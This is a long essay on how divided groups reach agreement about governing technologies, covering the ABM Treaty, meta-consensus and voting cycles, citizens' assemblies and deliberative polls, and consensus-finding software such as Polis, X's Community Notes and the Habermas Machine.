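*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) attributes much of the ABM Treaty to a community of American physicists, economists and strategists who developed the theory of arms control in the 1950s and early 1960s. The US government adopted the theory as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. No two nuclear-armed states had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience and relied on the experts' models of what might start one.

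The experts were divided. Adler describes them as several factions that shared common ground against the same rivals. Some of the scientists wanted complete disarmament and supported arms control as a temporary measure, while others expected to live with nuclear weapons indefinitely. This was an incompletely theorized agreement, although nobody used the term then, and it held together well enough to influence a government.

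Realists can explain the treaty without the experts. Nuclear war would have ruined both countries whatever their theorists believed. Missile defences were expensive, and an enemy could overwhelm them by building more missiles. Kosygin's reply in 1967 seems to favour Adler, since it suggests that Soviet leaders later changed their minds, but their interests had also changed. In 1967 only the Soviet Union was building a missile defence. By 1972 the United States was building one too, and Soviet leaders feared that American technology would prove better.

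Later events also fit the realist account. A network of scientists and strategists supported nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s, and the ideological conflict was over. Yet many of the programmes faltered, and *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* reports that observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty because it wanted defences against smaller states. In Rawls's terms, the treaty was closer to a truce than to an overlapping consensus, although it lasted thirty years and outlived the Soviet Union.

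Interests probably explain why the two governments wanted some limit. The experts' theory helps explain why they chose to limit defences, which would otherwise be a strange thing to give up. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial*, accept that power also matters. They suggest that cooperation may depend on how far states use their power to support practices that experts helped create.

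On either account, the superpowers reached agreements without sharing an ideology, which refutes the strict reading of the claim that shared values are needed. A defender could reply that they shared a value because both wanted their people to survive. If that is enough, almost any two governments already meet the condition, and it no longer explains why some technologies go ungoverned. It would exclude only actors who would accept the catastrophe, such as Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

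### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

People who disagree about which policy is best may still accept one another's values as legitimate, and agree on which disputed beliefs about the facts are credible and which options are worth considering. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer called these three kinds of agreement meta-consensus in a 2006 article.

The part about options can determine whether a vote settles anything. Suppose three groups of equal size are choosing whether to ban, license or freely allow a technology.

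| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Ban | License | Allow |
| **Group 2** | License | Allow | Ban |
| **Group 3** | Allow | Ban | License |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer a ban to a licence, groups 1 and 2 prefer a licence to free use, and groups 2 and 3 prefer free use to a ban. Whichever option the voters choose, two of the three groups would prefer another. This happens because group 3 ranks the middle option, licensing, last, perhaps because it thinks licensing would bring all the drawbacks of a ban and none of the safety. If discussion persuades its members to see the options as a scale from strict to lenient, they will rank licensing second. Licensing then beats each of the other options by two groups to one, even though no group has changed its first choice.

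König, Baumann and Coenen (2021), in *Emerging Technologies and Innovation*, propose meta-consensus as a more realistic goal for new technologies than the "broad societal consensus" that official reports often call for. They draw on a European project that brought together people with opposing views of synthetic biology, the redesign of living things for practical purposes. Industry representatives said engineered microbes would need less land because they would use plant material more efficiently. Many campaign groups expected a new market for plant material to take over more land and harm farmers in poor countries. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides also disagreed about what counted as a benefit.

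König and colleagues take as their model a dialogue about HIV prevention in Colorado, in which fundamentalist Christians and gay activists came to accept each other's values as legitimate. The two sides agreed on different methods for different places, such as sexually explicit leaflets in gay bars and other materials in schools where parents would object to the leaflets. König and colleagues suggest that opponents in the synthetic biology dispute could similarly combine measures that reflect each side's concerns, including product labels and protection for farmers whose crops the microbes might replace.

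The Colorado solution worked because a bar and a school can have different rules, but a system-altering technology often produces one result for everyone. The planet has one average temperature, so governments that disagree about how far to cool it cannot each have the temperature they want. König and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that farmers can try out digital tools on a small scale, whereas engineered genes may spread through wild populations and be impossible to recall.

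Some people will also refuse the first step. A government that uses AI to find and punish dissidents may call social order a legitimate value, but its victims have good reason to reject that claim. They could still negotiate with the government about a danger that threatens both, as the superpowers did.

### Avoiding a disaster and choosing a direction

Nuclear arms control aimed only to prevent an outcome that both sides feared, so they did not have to agree on what kind of world should follow. Some technologies also raise questions about what people want in the long run, such as how far to alter human nature or what to do with resources beyond the Earth. Fearing the same outcome does not help people who hope for different futures choose between them.

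The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose postponing that choice. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes that could end its prospects, then spend a long time working out what is worth doing before it takes any irreversible step. He and MacAskill call this period the long reflection. People would need to agree at the start to keep their options open, but they would not need to agree on values.

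Waiting has drawbacks, however, and people would disagree about whether to accept them. Someone dying of a disease that a forbidden technology could cure has a strong reason not to wait, as does someone who is already sure what God or justice requires. Hanson objected in 2021 that enforcing the pause would probably require a strong world government, which might entrench itself and suppress the changes it was supposed to consider. That government would need to use more force if fewer people agreed to wait.

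It is also uncertain whether long reflection would lead people to agree on values. Many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they predict different consequences, and better knowledge could settle their dispute. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts this but predicts that deep differences will remain. People now agree on goods such as health and wealth mostly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values people getting what they want can both support better hospitals. With much greater technological power, the first might aim for a life of constant bliss in which people hardly want anything, which the second would consider nearly worthless.

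Forethought argues that slight differences in how people reflect on morality could eventually lead them to very different values, just as walkers who set out together in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. This assumes that nothing draws their views together. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, reflection would tend to bring people closer to agreement. Forethought replies that most people might find the truth too strange to act on, or might prefer not to learn it.

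The argument also depends on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the good that is possible. If many futures would be almost equally good, rough agreement would be enough.

Forethought finds compromise more promising than convergence on the same values. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, one group could shape our own galaxy in a way that most people today would recognise as good, while another used distant galaxies to create as much happiness as possible. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. After considering arguments like these, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming humanity survives, from under 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent. Both figures are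 personal judgements that nobody can check.

Similar values can make a bargain harder. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but serve different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Either of them might strike a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, because they want different things from the same resources.

Such bargains work only if each party has some power and everyone keeps their promises. If a few people control everything, they don't need to trade with anyone else. Forethought hopes that AI far more capable than humans could make contracts unbreakable, but no such system exists. The freedom to bargain also allows extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he pays her, and he may end up worse off than if they had never met. A legal system might prevent such threats, but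 Forethought is not confident that everyone would accept one or that it would last.

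## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Bargains take people's wants as given, but discussion may change them, or at least help opponents agree on what they are arguing about, as it did in the Colorado dialogue on HIV prevention. A mini-public is an organised discussion among ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. Most people have never thought about stratospheric aerosols, so an ordinary opinion poll on the subject records little more than first reactions. A mini-public gives a better idea of what people would think if they had time to study it.

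### From lottery to recommendations

The citizens' assembly is the best-known kind of mini-public. Its organisers might write to 20,000 randomly chosen households and get 1,000 volunteers for 100 places. Volunteers tend to be better educated than the public. If 600 of the 1,000 have degrees, compared with 30 per cent of the population, the organisers would draw 30 members from the graduates and 70 from the other 400. They usually set similar quotas for age, sex and region, but no quota can correct for the fact that all 100 members were willing to give up several weekends.

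The members read briefing material that people with opposing views have checked for balance. They question experts and campaigners from different sides, then talk in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everybody gets to speak. At the end they draft recommendations and vote on them.

Ireland's assembly on abortion went through all these steps. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, spent five weekends on the subject. At the time, the constitution prohibited abortion unless the woman's life was at risk. The members heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. In a secret ballot, 64 per cent recommended making abortion lawful whatever the woman's reasons. A parliamentary committee then studied the proposals, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban. According to Backchannel's *A Global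 Citizens’ Assembly could be COP30’s boldest legacy*, members who had started on opposite sides came to express respect and even affection for one another.

Opinion polls had already found that most Irish voters wanted some change, so the assembly probably did more to reassure cautious politicians than to persuade the public. An assembly's support doesn't guarantee that voters will approve a proposal. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on the family and care that stemmed from a later assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the wording.

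### Deliberative Polling

The political scientist James Fishkin designed a different kind of mini-public, the Deliberative Poll, which measures how participants' opinions change without requiring them to agree on a joint text. Researchers interview a random sample of people and then invite them to a weekend of small-group discussions and question sessions with experts who hold competing views. At the end, the participants privately answer the same questions again. Some polls also survey a control group of similar people who stay at home, to see whether opinion would have changed anyway.

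*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives results from nine deliberative polls. In one, 232 customers of a Texas electricity company discussed how to meet future demand. Among those with a clear first choice, support for conservation rose from 17 to 51 per cent, while support for new wind and solar plants fell from 69 to 29 per cent. The number of people with a clear first choice rose from 149 to 224.

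Another poll brought together 343 Australians shortly before the 1999 referendum on replacing the Queen as head of state with a president appointed by parliament. At first only 21 per cent of those with a clear preference liked that option best, and most of the others wanted a directly elected president. By the end, 64 per cent preferred the proposal. About 55 per cent of voters rejected it in the referendum. The poll may have been a good guide to what Australians would have thought after a weekend of study, but very few voters had studied the proposal that way.

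### How discussion can break a voting cycle

List and colleagues used these polls to test whether discussion helps a group avoid voting cycles like the one described earlier. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose among a ban on a technology, a moratorium lasting some years, and a licence for approved users.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Ban | Moratorium | Licence |
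| **Group 2** | Moratorium | Licence | Ban |
| **Group 3** | Licence | Ban | Moratorium |

A majority prefers the ban to the moratorium, the moratorium to the licence, and the licence to the ban. If two options face each other first and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins. For example, the ban beats the moratorium but then loses to the licence. A chair who sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results by holding that option back until the second vote.

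As in the earlier example, the cycle disappears if discussion leads group 3 to rank the middle option, here the moratorium, second. The moratorium then beats both rivals, whatever order the chair chooses. Each group now has a favourite point on a shared scale from strict to lenient, and likes options less the further they are from it. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and they rule out majority cycles.

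List and colleagues measured how orderly a group's rankings were by the largest share of members whose rankings were single-peaked on the same scale. In the example, that share rises from two-thirds to 100 per cent. Across 13 issues in the nine polls, it rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The largest rise, from 52 to 80 per cent, came when residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns discussed sharing property tax revenue.

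The New Haven poll also included an experiment in which half the participants discussed taxes first and the local airport second, and the other half discussed them in the reverse order. In both halves, rankings on taxes became more orderly mostly while participants were discussing taxes, which suggests that the discussion itself caused the change.

Participants' agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues. They often came to agree more on what the choice was about while disagreeing more on what to do.

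On the three issues that the public had already debated heavily, the average gain was about zero. Participants who finished with more factual knowledge became more orderly on these issues, but those who finished with less became less orderly. These results are a reason to hold a mini-public while a technology is still obscure, which is also when Collingridge thought it easiest to steer. They matter less for treaties, which seldom depend on majority votes. If the three groups in the example were countries, group 1 could lose the vote and still impose its own ban, and group 3 could keep issuing licences.

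### A hundred people for the whole world

In 2021 civil society organisations held the first citizens' assembly with members from around the world, the Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis Evaluation Report* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map, giving more weight to populous areas. Local organisations near each point recruited four to six candidates, and a second lottery chose one of them, so that the final group matched the world's mix of ages, education and attitudes to climate change. The members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks and wrote a declaration for COP26, that year's UN climate conference.

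The lottery was less random than planned. The pandemic prevented door-to-door visits in many places, and one recruiter in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Some recruiters turned to acquaintances or relatives of friends instead. Taking part was also hard for some members. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her translator, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

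A more serious problem was the narrow range of opinion in the discussions. Neither denial of climate change nor radical criticism of capitalism featured in them, although 32 per cent of members did not regard climate change as a global crisis when they were selected. The evaluators suggest that the choice of expert evidence was partly responsible, because the committee advising on it prioritised action possible within five years. The experts recorded their talks in advance, so members had little chance to challenge the experts, and many members came to see the facilitators as teachers. The lead evaluator had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and another evaluator had taken notes in its meetings. These ties gave them some reason to be lenient, which makes their criticisms more credible.

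With 100 members, each stood for about 79 million people. A community that makes up 1 per cent of humanity has a fair chance of being missed altogether. In a simple random sample of 100, that chance is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

or 37 per cent. The 2021 lottery picked 18 places in China and 18 in India but none in the Pacific islands, some of which rising seas may make uninhabitable.

The organisers of the next global assembly therefore gave extra weight to regions threatened by climate change. Its 105 members discussed food and climate in 14 three-hour online sessions between January and March 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. They agreed on 22 calls to action, including one for at least three-quarters of farming subsidies to reward sustainable practice. Rich Wilson, whose foundation helped to run the assembly, writes in Democracy Without Borders'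 *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) that every call had at least 85 per cent support. He adds that support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points.

Wilson takes this as proof that people reach such conclusions by themselves when they have time and evidence. He does not compare the participants with people who saw different evidence or none, so the choice of experts could have produced much of the agreement, as it may have in 2021.

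Defenders have a better answer to the complaint about numbers. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* explains that the aim is good conversation, which larger groups would make harder, rather than mass participation. The political theorist John Dryzek, in his foreword to the evaluation of the 2021 assembly, recommends comparing the assembly with existing alternatives, such as haphazard UN consultations and campaign groups based mostly in rich countries. Neither draws its participants by lot from the whole world. These arguments make a good case for listening to a global assembly, but a much weaker one for letting it make decisions.

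### Genes, aerosols and AI

Mini-publics have also considered particular technologies. In 2022, a citizens' jury (a small mini-public) of 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions met near Cambridge to discuss editing the genes of human embryos. A large majority wanted the British government to consider changing the law to allow it for serious conditions. The jurors knew better than most people what it is like to live with such conditions, but this also makes their verdict a poor guide to the views of the wider public, who would have to live with inherited genetic changes too.

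Nick Pidgeon and colleagues (2013) held workshops in three British cities about a proposed geoengineering experiment that would have pumped water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high to test equipment for spraying aerosols. Almost all the participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were fully comfortable with using aerosols against climate change. A yes-or-no poll on geoengineering would have missed this distinction between research and use, which a regulator could write into a rule.

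The largest exercises on AI are Deliberative Polls by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should treat their users, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. Meta, which owns Facebook, was a partner in that poll and in another a year later on AI agents, systems that can plan and act for a user. Five more companies, including Microsoft and the AI developer Cohere, joined for another poll on agents in November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India.

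*People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that these participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. Discussion made them more open to risky uses with safeguards, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms instead of guessing. These findings are useful to a company designing a product.

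### Who sets the question

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions for 2025 as how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them. Neither covers whether companies should build more powerful agents, or how quickly. Participants could have called for a moratorium in their small groups, but the questions gave them little reason to discuss one. The companies also decide what to do with the answers. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes public feedback as a complement to what the company hears from experts and others.

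Academics can have the same power over the agenda. Fishkin and his colleagues asked a panel of liberal and conservative political scientists to compile the proposals for a Deliberative Poll on reforming American democracy, according to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. Including both sides protects against party bias, but participants may never see an idea that neither side's experts like.

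Defenders can point out that citizens can also choose the question. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has picked the topics for other citizens' assemblies since 2019. Nothing similar exists for the AI companies' polls. A company would take a real risk by letting such a council ask whether it should release a product at all.

### Polarisation and fading opinions

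Cass Sunstein, who proposed incompletely theorized agreement, has also warned that discussion can make people more extreme. When most members of a group lean the same way, they hear more arguments for that side than against it, and some take a stronger position to win the others' approval. In 2005 he and two colleagues put about 60 people into small groups in Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and in conservative Colorado Springs. One question was whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. After the discussions, the Boulder groups supported it more strongly and the Colorado Springs groups were more opposed.

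Unlike this experiment, Deliberative Polls mix people with different views, give them balanced material and do not ask for a group verdict. In 2019, one poll brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared the participants with a control group and found that supporters of the two parties moved much closer on policy and felt less hostile to one another. According to a passage Levine quotes in *the “America in One Room” experiment*, proposals far to the right typically lost support among Republicans, and proposals far to the left typically lost support among Democrats.

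This reply is strong when organisers actually bring opposing views into the room. It is weaker for the Global Assembly of 2021, where the members had different opinions on paper but the discussions covered a narrow range.

The new opinions may also fade. According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants in the American poll eventually returned to their old views but remained more active in civic life. Lerner, Siu and Bradburn, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that about a year later participants still differed from the control group in their voting intentions and actual voting. They attribute this to a lasting rise in political engagement. The weekend therefore seems to have raised participants' interest in politics for longer than it moderated their views.

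A moratorium on a technology might have to last for decades, and the politicians who maintain it would depend on voters who had never attended the deliberative weekend. A defender could compare the participants to jurors, whose verdict stands even if they later forget the evidence, but that comparison only works for a decision somebody can carry out at once.

### What governments do with the results

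The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reviewed nearly 300 mini-publics in 2020. In about three-quarters of the 55 cases for which it had follow-up data, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. The true rate is probably lower, because authorities that ignore a mini-public have little reason to report it. Many of the cases also concerned local matters such as town planning, where the body that asked for advice could act on it alone.

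Governments find it harder to keep such promises on climate policy. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–2020 climate convention "without filter". The convention's 150 members produced 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and the government weakened many others. Several became law, but the members later gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

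A permanent assembly is harder to ignore than a one-off event. South Korea's parliament created a legal basis for a permanent assembly on climate policy in March 2026, and the assembly started work in May, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that October. The assembly can advise the government, but its advice is not binding.

No world government exists to receive a global assembly's advice. The 2021 assembly had no formal channel to the negotiators at COP26. Its organisers obtained an endorsement from Guterres and speaking slots at five events, but acknowledged that the assembly had little influence on the conference. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *People in the Lead*, the 2026 assembly had more official support, including from Brazil, which had presided over COP30, and its organisers expected an invitation to report to COP31.

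COP31 ended in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 without agreement on a main outcome document, according to Bianet's *COP31*. Governments rejected a final proposal that did not mention fossil fuels, but they offered no alternative, as reported in Common Dreams' *'COP32 Must Not Repeat This Betrayal,' Campaigners Say After Failed Climate Summit*. Better access for the assembly's 105 citizens would probably not have changed this, because the negotiators were defending national interests that the assembly could not change.

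Mini-publics can help with two of the three supposed preconditions, shared understanding and shared values. They give participants an informed view of a technology, and they show which trade-offs between values people accept after hearing the other side. Both effects are largely limited to participants unless the wider public hears about the result and trusts it. Mini-publics do much less for the third precondition, coordination institutions, because they cannot bind states to commitments to each other.

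Suppose, for example, that an assembly in each country in the first two-country game at the beginning recommends cutting emissions. The payoffs stay the same, so both governments still do better by carrying on. A government that carries on while the other cuts gains 2. The recommendation changes its choice, whatever the other government does, only if it would lose more than 2 in political support by ignoring the assembly. Voters can impose that loss if they know about the recommendation, agree with it and can remove their leaders. China had 18 of the 100 places in the 2021 Global Assembly, but its government does not face competitive elections.

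## Software that looks for agreement in large groups

A citizens' assembly gives about a hundred people time to think, but nearly everyone else has to trust their conclusions. Since 2012, programmers have tried to involve thousands of people by writing software that gives each person a much smaller task, such as voting on short statements. Most of this software uses bridging, which ranks statements by how much support they get from people who usually disagree with each other, rather than by total support.

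### How Polis works

Polis is free software that governments, campaign groups and companies have used to consult the public. An organiser posts a question and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to statements, which makes trolling less rewarding, but they can add their own for others to vote on.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software they developed handles the votes:

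1. It puts the votes in a table (a matrix) with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and it leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven.
2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map. Votes on 200 statements give 200 numbers per person, but many of them go together. People who want Uber drivers to hold a professional licence, for example, may nearly all want Uber to pay local taxes. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the two combinations of votes on which participants differ most and uses them as the map's axes.
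3. It divides the people on the map into two to five clusters that voted alike.
4. For each statement, it estimates the share of each cluster that agrees and multiplies those shares together.

Suppose there are two clusters, and the larger one contains 80 per cent of the participants.

| | Larger cluster agrees | Smaller cluster agrees | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement 1** | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
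| **Statement 2** | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Statement 1 would easily win an ordinary vote, but statement 2 has twice the Polis score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that one small cluster can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it, even if every other cluster supports it. This protects minorities, but it also gives a small cluster a near-veto over what counts as consensus.

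The software adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each cluster's votes to stop a few early votes from producing an extreme score. Nine agreements out of ten therefore count as 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent.

### What the clusters depend on

The score can change without anyone changing their vote. Suppose the larger cluster, where 60 per cent agree with statement 2, contains two equal-sized camps, one with 100 per cent support and the other with 20 per cent. If the software treats the camps as separate clusters, the score falls from 0.36 to 1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A statement with 60 per cent support in all three clusters would score about 0.22.

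Polis updates its clusters as votes come in, starting each time from the previous result, so the final clusters depend partly on how the conversation unfolded. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and, for 112 of them, recalculated the number of clusters from the final votes alone. The result matched the number Polis had reported in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Neither number is necessarily the right one, yet organisers and journalists usually present the clusters as a finding about the public. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis, which Polis uses, was not designed for yes-or-no data.

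Organisers influence the result too. In the typical conversation they wrote 23 statements before anyone voted, and in about half of the conversations participants' statements appeared only after the organisers approved them. The software also favours already popular statements when it chooses what to show next. Under its usual formula, a statement that ten people have all agreed with gets 121 times as much weight as one that ten people have all disagreed with, other things being equal. Unpopular ideas therefore have few chances to gain support. Because of a programming error, the software did not apply this weighting from March 2025 to July 2026.

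Participants may not feel that the output represents them well. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by one from Polis.

### Uber in Taiwan

Polis became famous through vTaiwan, a consultation project that volunteer programmers ran with Taiwan's government. Uber had arrived in 2013 and paid little attention to existing rules, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Uber Stays in Taiwan, But at a Price* (2020). In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan asked the public how the government should regulate Uber. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, count 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. Polis divided the participants into supporters and opponents of Uber, although its map showed them spread continuously between two ends. Moats and Tseng think the statements contained more varied positions than this division suggests.

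The points of agreement set the agenda for a livestreamed meeting in August between Uber, government ministries and the taxi trade. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences, and a large taxi company promised better service in exchange for prices that varied with demand, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. The government agreed in May 2016 to adopt the points of agreement. Under one of them, a car booked through an app would no longer have to be yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street.

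This did not settle the conflict. Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped run the meeting and later became Taiwan's digital minister, told an interviewer that Uber's app could keep operating without a local company (archive.tw, 2016). That December the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport to about US$780,000 (*Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan*, Fortune, 2016). Uber suspended its service as the fines mounted and returned two months later, after talks with the authorities (Toh, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*, 2017). In late 2019 the government effectively forced Uber to join a programme for taxis. Polis had helped to find rules that most participants could accept, but the company came under them only after fines and several years of bargaining.

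### Why vTaiwan faded

According to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Tang co-wrote, vTaiwan held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, and 80 per cent of them led to legislative action. But in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck quotes Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, as saying that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. Hsu said legislators did not take it seriously because the government had no duty to adopt its recommendations.

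Tang adds that most of the volunteers moved to pandemic work in 2020. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation if the major decisions had stopped two years earlier. When the project resumed, it was much smaller. An exercise on AI regulation in December 2024 drew 104 online voters and 44 workshop participants, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a group of five to seven active volunteers with no direct government support. The group still has some influence. Its coordinator reports that Taiwan's human rights commission used some of its feedback in the commission's advice on an AI bill.

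The government's own platform, Join, has lasted better. According to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, roughly half the population has used it, and officials must give a reasoned response to any proposal that 5,000 people support, though they can still refuse it. Schmachtenberger cites Taiwan's digital democracy as a step towards his "third attractor". Taiwan's experience suggests that such a step depends less on the software than on whether officials have to answer the people who use it.

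### Community Notes

Bridging reaches a much larger audience through Community Notes on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes to correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta has modelled its own programme on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in several languages.

X's software fits a model that predicts how each person will rate each note:

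predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous rater *u* is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, so their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note after the model has allowed for their viewpoints and generosity. The model infers viewpoints from which raters tend to rate notes alike, without labels for who is on the left or the right.

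X shows a note to everyone if the note's intercept is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint factor of 1 and 10 have a factor of −1. All are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.2. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0.

| | Average from the 90 | Average from the 10 | Overall average | f_n | i_n | Shown? |
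|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Note A** | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| **Note B** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For note A, the model predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings. The note stays hidden even though 90 per cent of raters found it helpful. The real procedure makes it even harder for a partisan note to succeed. It penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large viewpoint factors, so the model tends to attribute a note's good ratings to a shared viewpoint when one can account for them.

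According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), the model uses only one scale of opinion to avoid fitting accidental patterns. But a note about vaccines might divide people by their trust in doctors, which may not match the usual political divide, so *Two Fault Lines* (2026) tests a version with two scales.

People on both sides can also agree on something false, so a high intercept does not guarantee accuracy. The notes that X displays do seem fairly reliable on at least one subject. In 2024 the public health researcher John Ayers and colleagues checked 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97 per cent of them accurate.

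Speed and coverage are bigger weaknesses. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90 per cent of the notes written on X since 2021 had never appeared publicly. Those that appeared in 2025 took about two weeks on average. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that once a note appeared, a post got about 46 per cent fewer further reposts than it otherwise would have. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared.

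Much of the delay comes from bridging, since a note has to wait for ratings from people who usually disagree. AI systems now write some notes, alone or with people, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. This can speed up the writing, but the notes still need those ratings.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new sentences, while Polis and Community Notes can only choose among those that somebody has already written. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024.

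Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then combines these predicted rankings like ballots in an election to choose the best draft. The members criticise it in writing, the language model drafts revisions in response, and the group votes on the result.

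The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those written by human mediators, and their views on the questions often moved closer together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the machine's statements took account of dissenters' views as well as the majority's, and that just over 56 per cent of participants preferred them. An even split would have been 50 per cent, so the advantage was modest. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the study does not show that the machine can outperform a trained professional. The same team obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly, but that is not an independent replication.

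Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never wanted discussion designed to produce consensus. People might need to discover that they disagree, and a system trained to maximise endorsement could hide their disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) offers a partial answer by defining the machine's "common ground" as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement of common ground could also set out where the group disagrees, so that people could deal with those points by vote or negotiation. This resembles the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer described.

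*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine does not inform people about the issue either. A group that shares a misconception may therefore get a well-written statement of that misconception. Citizens' assemblies address this, at least partly, by having members question experts.

A language model can also change the meaning of what people write. In one vTaiwan event about a law against fraud, organisers used AI to remove offensive or emotional wording from participants' opinions. One opinion contained a Mandarin word that can mean either a driver or someone who withdraws cash for fraudsters. The AI replaced it with a phrase meaning "basic labour of the fraud gangsters", which confused other participants. The organisers noticed this error because the result was so odd, but a slight softening of someone's demand would be much harder to spot.

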